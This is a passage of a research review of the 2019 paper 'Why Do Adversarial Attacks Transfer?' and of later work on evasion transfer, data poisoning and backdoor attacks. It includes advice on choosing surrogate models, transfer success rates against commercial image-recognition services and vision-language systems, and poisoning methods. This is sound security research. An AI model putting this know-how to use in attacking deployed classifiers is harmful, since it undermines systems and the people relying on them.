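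Demontis and colleagues mention this exception for linear targets but omit it from their summary. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a later survey of poisoning, also omits it, reporting only that matching the complexity of the surrogate and target makes the attack more effective. On this evidence, an attacker who expects a linear target would do better to start with strongly regularized logistic regression. The same surrogate was useless against the RBF SVMs on digits, leaving their error at 4%.

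### How well alignment predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested how well R predicts transfer by correlating it, across all pairs of models, with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under the white-box attack. They also checked whether a high R went with similar perturbations by correlating the perturbations computed on the surrogate with those computed on the target.

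| Experiment | Correlation of R with the error ratio | Correlation of R with the similarity of perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, MNIST89 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Evasion, DREBIN | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Poisoning, MNIST89 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Poisoning, LFW | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. R accounts for about 83% of the variation in the error ratio for evasion on digits, about 48% for evasion on DREBIN, and about 10% for poisoning. All four correlations are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the differences between surrogates unexplained. The theory is therefore much better supported for evasion than for poisoning, although according to the paper's abstract the results hold for both.

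Some of the weakness may come from the error ratio. It includes mistakes the model makes without any attack, so when the white-box attack does little damage, even a useless transferred attack gets a high ratio. With 10% poison, the white-box attack raised the low-complexity SVM's error on digits from 4% to 7%. A transferred attack with no effect would have a ratio of 4/7, or 0.57. The ratio also goes above 1 when transferred poison raised the error more than the white-box attack did. A test based on the increase in loss would have been closer to the formula.

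### The statistical tests

To check that the differences between high and low complexity were not due to chance, Demontis and colleagues counted how often one version beat the other in the 10 repetitions. If complexity made no difference, each repetition would be like a coin toss, and the probability that one version or the other won all 10 would be about 0.002. The probability of a 9 to 1 split or a more uneven one would be 0.02. For 8 to 2 or more uneven, it would be 0.11, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

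For evasion, every comparison was statistically significant for both targets and surrogates, so the differences were consistent even where they were small. On digits at ε = 1, for example, the two neural-network surrogates had significantly different transfer rates of 19% and 21%.

The poisoning results are less uniform. On faces, none of the comparisons between high- and low-complexity surrogates was significant, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.75. Demontis and colleagues think the small training sets are probably the cause. The comparison of the two logistic targets on faces was also not significant (p = 0.10).

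In the poisoning experiments on digits, every comparison between low- and high-complexity surrogates was statistically significant, but the better surrogate varied by model. Low-complexity surrogates had higher transfer rates for logistic regression (17% against 13%) and ridge (17% against 15%), while high-complexity surrogates had higher rates for the linear SVM (11% against 6%) and the RBF SVM (13% against 10%). Because the test is two-sided, a low p-value doesn't indicate which surrogate transferred better. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that a more variable loss even helped the SVM surrogates, and conclude that for poisoning, the variability of the loss (V) matters less than alignment.

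The tests account for only a narrow kind of random variation, since each repetition on faces drew 900 of the same 1,288 images and the repetitions overlapped heavily. Each algorithm also had only two settings per task, too few to tell whether transfer improves steadily with regularization or peaks somewhere between them.

### The paper's advice and its limits

Demontis and colleagues advise attackers to use a low-complexity surrogate for evasion, such as a strongly regularized one. They say this has a similar effect to averaging the gradients of several surrogates and takes less computation, but they ran no experiment comparing the two. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) said their own results partly conflict with the advice on regularization.

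For poisoning, the paper recommends finding out how strongly the target is regularized and training a surrogate to match. It cites existing techniques for estimating the target's regularization, but doing so would require more access to the target than the paper's threat model allows.

"Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?" advises defenders to evaluate their models with these measures and to prefer simpler, more strongly regularized ones, as long as they still do their original job well. On digits, choosing such models barely reduced accuracy. On DREBIN, the more strongly regularized neural network missed 11% of malware before any attack, compared with 5% for the less regularized one, so a defender would have to weigh resistance to attack against ordinary detection.

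Demontis and colleagues tested only two-class tasks and leave tasks with more classes to future work. They also suggest studying attackers with partial knowledge of the target, and applications such as cybersecurity, where there are further limits on what an attacker can change.

The other limit is that the poisoning experiments use neural networks only as targets. Demontis and colleagues considered efficient availability poisoning of such networks an open problem. According to *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), the 2017 attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues reduced the accuracy of neural networks by less than 1%. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) introduced an attack that generates thousands of poisoned points in one pass and reduces the accuracy of convolutional networks, although the loss was still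 not much larger than the fraction of poisoned data.

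## Which conclusions have held up since 2019?

Later research on transfer has mostly studied evasion attacks on neural networks that classify photographs. The results support the role of gradient alignment, but they show that the advice to use simple surrogates does not always hold, and they are mixed on whether regularization protects a target. The attack budgets below are the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

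### Alignment and shared features

In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) proved limits on the probability that an attack transfers, and Zhang and colleagues later adapted one of them. The proof scales the two models' input gradients to length 1. If the cosine of the angle between them is R, their tips are √(2 − 2R) apart. To first order, the effects of a perturbation of length ε on the two scaled models can therefore differ by at most ε√(2 − 2R). This limit is zero when the gradients point the same way and about 1.41ε when they are at right angles, so a higher R guarantees that more of the attack carries over.

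The bound also depends on smoothness, which the 2019 formula leaves out because it treats the loss as linear. If the curvature of the loss is at most σ, then after a step of length ε the loss differs from the linear prediction by at most σε²/2. Doubling the step length quadruples this maximum error. The gradient of a smooth surrogate therefore stays accurate over longer steps.

The bound is very loose as a prediction. Zhang's group measured an average R of 0.14 between two common network designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At that value, the two effects can differ by 1.31ε, more than the largest possible effect on the surrogate, ε, so the bound doesn't guarantee any effect on the target. Yet attacks computed on a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16 71% of the time at a budget of 8.

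The empirical evidence for R is stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates in many ways and checked which of their properties correlated with attack success. Across eight targets and three budgets, the correlation with success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 for gradient similarity and from 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness. Together, the two accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. On CIFAR-10, similarity mattered less and smoothness more as the budget grew. For one target, DenseNet-121, the correlation with similarity fell from 0.88 at a budget of 4 to 0.59 at 16, while the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70. This makes sense if R describes the gradients only at the attack's starting point.

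Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found a similar link in networks that were adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked inputs. For each pixel, they recorded whether raising its value would increase the loss, decrease it or barely change it, and compared these maps between networks. The maps of adversarially trained classifiers overlapped, even between different designs, while those of ordinary classifiers had almost nothing in common. Attacks also transferred better between the adversarially trained classifiers.

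At a budget of 4, for example, attacks computed on an adversarially trained vision transformer fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 7.4% of images, which is 23% of the white-box rate. Attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images, although the two networks have the same architecture.

The pattern also appeared in systems that answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed only the image encoder. Attacks computed with an ordinary encoder succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against systems with adversarially trained encoders. Attacks computed with one adversarially trained encoder succeeded 6% to 12% of the time against systems with a different one, compared with white-box rates of 13% to 14%.

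Ilyas et al. offered a rival explanation of transfer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the correct class but that a tiny change can reverse. In one experiment, they altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then labeled each image with the class the network had wrongly chosen. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help predict those classes. On this view, attacks transfer because models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features.

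The feature explanation is compatible with the alignment explanation. If two models rely on the same fragile patterns, their losses rise in similar directions, so their gradients align. Shared features would then explain the alignment, and R would measure how strong it is. But the feature explanation has to cover more than fragile patterns, because adversarially trained networks share weaknesses with each other even though their training discourages them from using such patterns. Wang's group found that the pixels these networks are sensitive to are concentrated on the meaningful parts of the image, so models may share robust features too.

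### Simple surrogates

The 2019 advice to regularize the surrogate strongly has a limit. Zhang and colleagues found that mild adversarial training improves a surrogate but strong adversarial training makes it worse. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8, mild training of a ResNet-18 surrogate raised its success against a ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 87.8%. Against DenseNet-121, however, mild training lowered success from 93.0% to 92.2% at the same budget, and from 70.7% to 65.3% at a budget of 4.

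They explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Mild training makes the surrogate much smoother and reduces its gradient similarity to the target only a little. Stronger training keeps reducing similarity but adds little smoothness, because the surrogate is already smooth. They suggest that similarity falls because the surrogate learns from altered images while the target learned from clean ones.

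Attacks on three commercial image-recognition services show both the benefit and the harm. The surrogates were ResNet-50 networks trained on ten classes of larger photographs. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Surrogate's training | Amazon, budget 8 / 16 | Baidu, budget 8 / 16 | Alibaba, budget 8 / 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4 / 13.4 | 30.0 / 53.8 | 18.6 / 52.2 |
| Mild adversarial | 9.6 / 24.0 | 38.2 / 60.4 | 35.0 / 82.6 |
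| Strong adversarial | 7.8 / 16.0 | 22.2 / 53.4 | 15.6 / 60.0 |

Mild training was best in every column. Strong training was worse than ordinary training at a budget of 8 but about as good or better at 16.

Other training methods also show that smoothness isn't enough. The next table gives results for ResNet-18 surrogates against a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, with similarity figures from a separate measurement on the same two designs. All four alternatives to ordinary training generally make the surrogate smoother.

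| Surrogate's training | Gradient similarity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 71% |
| Mild adversarial | 0.14 | 83% |
| Penalty on the size of input gradients | 0.14 | 93% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.20 | 94% |
| Label smoothing | 0.05 | 45–47% |

Label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of the correct class, made the surrogate smoother but cut its similarity to the target by two thirds, and attacks transferred much less successfully. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights that still work well after a small change to them. Its surrogates were less smooth than those trained with the gradient penalty, but their attacks usually transferred better on CIFAR-10. On the larger photographs, the gradient penalty usually did better.

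The penalty on input gradients is the closest of these methods to what Demontis and colleagues had in mind, and it worked very well. Their advice therefore holds when regularization leaves the surrogate's gradients similar to the target's, but fails when it makes the surrogate learn something different from what the target has learned.

In some settings, using a simpler surrogate also helps attacks transfer only slightly. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted image encoders from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to favor simpler functions. Attacks from the simplest ResNet-50 surrogate reduced a ResNet-101's accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 55.3% for those from the unadjusted one.

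#### Evidence for complex surrogates

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that directions that fool certain two-layer neural networks also fool linear classifiers, while the reverse need not hold. This seems to favor complex surrogates, but they compared two types of model, whereas Demontis and colleagues compared settings within one learning algorithm. Both results can be true, since a neural network may be a better surrogate than a linear classifier, and a regularized neural network may be better still.

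The 2022 study of commercial services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, was more pessimistic. It found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer, and concluded that surrogate properties interact so chaotically that attackers must rely on trial and error. Zhang and colleagues used that study's code to run their own tests on commercial services and disagreed. Some of the difference may arise because a simple correlation can easily miss a benefit that first rises and then falls.

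#### Do robust models make good surrogates?

Two recent studies give different answers on whether a surrogate's robustness affects how well its attacks transfer. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to white-box attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. They used these ten models as surrogates against the other defended models. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness doesn't matter much. With only ten surrogates, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

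Whether the surrogate was defended at all mattered much more. Attacks from undefended surrogates raised the average error of undefended CIFAR-10 targets from 6% to 77%, while attacks from defended surrogates raised it to between 21% and 28%. Defended surrogates worked better against defended targets, raising the error from 12% to between 19% and 21%, compared with 15% for undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues therefore advise attackers to choose a surrogate that matches the target. Demontis and colleagues had recommended matching for poisoning but not for evasion.

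*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that attacks from adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than attacks from ordinary ones, whether or not the target was adversarially trained. They reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained targets to 13%, compared with 48% for attacks from ordinary surrogates. For ordinary targets, the figures were 27% and 33%.

The two studies agree about defended targets but disagree about undefended ones, perhaps because they used different perturbation budgets. Awad and colleagues used a budget of 16, whereas Fenaux's group used 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Adversarially trained surrogates are smooth but less similar to ordinary targets, and smoothness matters more when the budget is large. The commercial services showed the same shift between budgets of 8 and 16. The studies also used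 different attacks and models, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

Wang and colleagues warn that a budget as large as 16 can also cause errors through distortion alone, even if the models share no weakness. In their tests on ordinary classifiers, the average success rate of the best-transferring attack fell from 71.9% at a budget of 16 to 14.3% at 4.

### Regularized targets

Demontis and colleagues advised defenders to prefer simpler, more regularized models. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for transferred attacks. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a network's weights. A high rate acts as regularization because it steers training towards solutions where the loss is flatter. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

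| Learning rate | No attack | Transferred attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |

The less regularized networks, trained at low learning rates, resisted transferred attacks much better but did worse against query attacks, in which the attacker learns from the target's outputs. Reducing weight decay, which directly penalizes large weights, also improved resistance to transferred attacks.

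Zimmer and Karame back their finding with an upper bound on transfer, but the bound gives mixed support. All else being equal, a more curved loss or larger gradients in the target raise the bound, which allows more transfer. Only lower gradient similarity lowers the bound. Their argument therefore requires similarity to fall enough to outweigh the other changes.

The 2019 formula also allows regularization to make a target safer against white-box attacks but more vulnerable to transferred ones. The increase in the target's loss is roughly ε × S × R, and regularization reduces S but can raise R. Suppose a weakly regularized target has S = 10 and R = 0.1. A white-box attack, for which R = 1, raises its loss by 10ε, and a transferred attack raises it by 1ε. If regularization halves S to 5 and raises R to 0.3, the white-box increase falls to 5ε, but the transferred increase grows to 1.5ε. If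 R rises only to 0.15, the transferred increase falls to 0.75ε.

This reconciliation is an interpretation, not a result from either paper. It fits the 2019 digit experiments, where regularizing the target SVM raised R but reduced S by more, so the transferred attack did less damage. In Zimmer and Karame's networks, R may have changed more than S.

The gain at low learning rates may also depend on the attacker's choices. All ten surrogates in the attack used default training settings. A target trained at an unusually low rate would differ from them, but an attacker who guessed the rate could train surrogates at the same rate. Training at the low rate also reduced accuracy without any attack by 12 percentage points.

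Tuning several settings together gave a better compromise. Zimmer and Karame's best single model had an accuracy of 87% without an attack, 51% under transferred attack and 30% under query attack. An adversarially trained model with almost the same ordinary accuracy did better, at 69% under transferred attack and 68% under query attack. Adversarial training makes networks smoother, so a smooth target isn't necessarily easy to attack by transfer. An adversarially trained target has small gradients, and they align poorly with those of the attacker's surrogates unless the surrogates are adversarially trained too.

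Fenaux and colleagues also found that defended targets had a much lower error than undefended ones when the surrogates were undefended. An attacker who knows that the target is defended can switch to a defended surrogate. But in a game-theoretic analysis of the results, revealing that the target is defended lowered its accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

Not every kind of simplicity protects a model, even against white-box attacks. Chang and colleagues made a ResNet-50 favor simpler functions, meaning ones that respond more to gradual changes across an image than to fine detail, and its accuracy under a standard white-box attack fell from 41% to 27%. Such a network can still have large input gradients, so the result doesn't contradict the 2019 paper's findings about S. Choosing a simpler model is therefore unsafe unless the defender also checks its gradients.

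### Poisoning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns evasion. Later work on poisoning supports the value of regularization more clearly than it supports the paper's explanation of why attacks transfer.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, pointed out that earlier studies had kept the strength of regularization fixed during an attack. In practice, developers use the data to choose that strength, so poisoning can change it. When the researchers included this effect in the attacker's optimization problem, regularization still reduced the damage to logistic regression. Earlier tests with fixed settings had made the models look more fragile than they were.

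The Cagliari group extended its work on complexity to backdoor attacks, which poison a model so that it misclassifies inputs containing a chosen trigger. In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, including Demontis, Biggio and Roli, found that a model's complexity affects how quickly it learns the trigger. With some settings, the model stayed accurate on clean inputs and the backdoor failed. This agrees with the 2019 finding that complex targets are easier to poison, although backdoor attacks, unlike the availability attacks in the 2019 paper, don't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

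Availability attacks on neural networks have remained difficult when the attacker controls only a small part of the training data. Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, had more success by slightly altering every training image with perturbations normally used for evasion. The poisoned data also harmed networks of other designs. This result fits the idea of shared features, because a network that learns the misleading patterns in altered images does badly on clean ones. But an attacker who can alter the whole training set has far more power than the one in the 2019 paper, who can only add to it.

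Cinà, Vascon and colleagues, from the same group, showed in *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) that a heuristic poisoning attack can do as much damage to linear classifiers as the two-level optimization, with much less computation. Because the heuristic doesn't follow the poisoning gradient, the alignment of poisoning gradients can't directly explain how well such an attack transfers.

The claim that gradient alignment predicts the transfer of poisoning attacks still depends mainly on the weak correlations in the 2019 experiments. The group's later survey of poisoning and its SecML tutorial include no new test of it.
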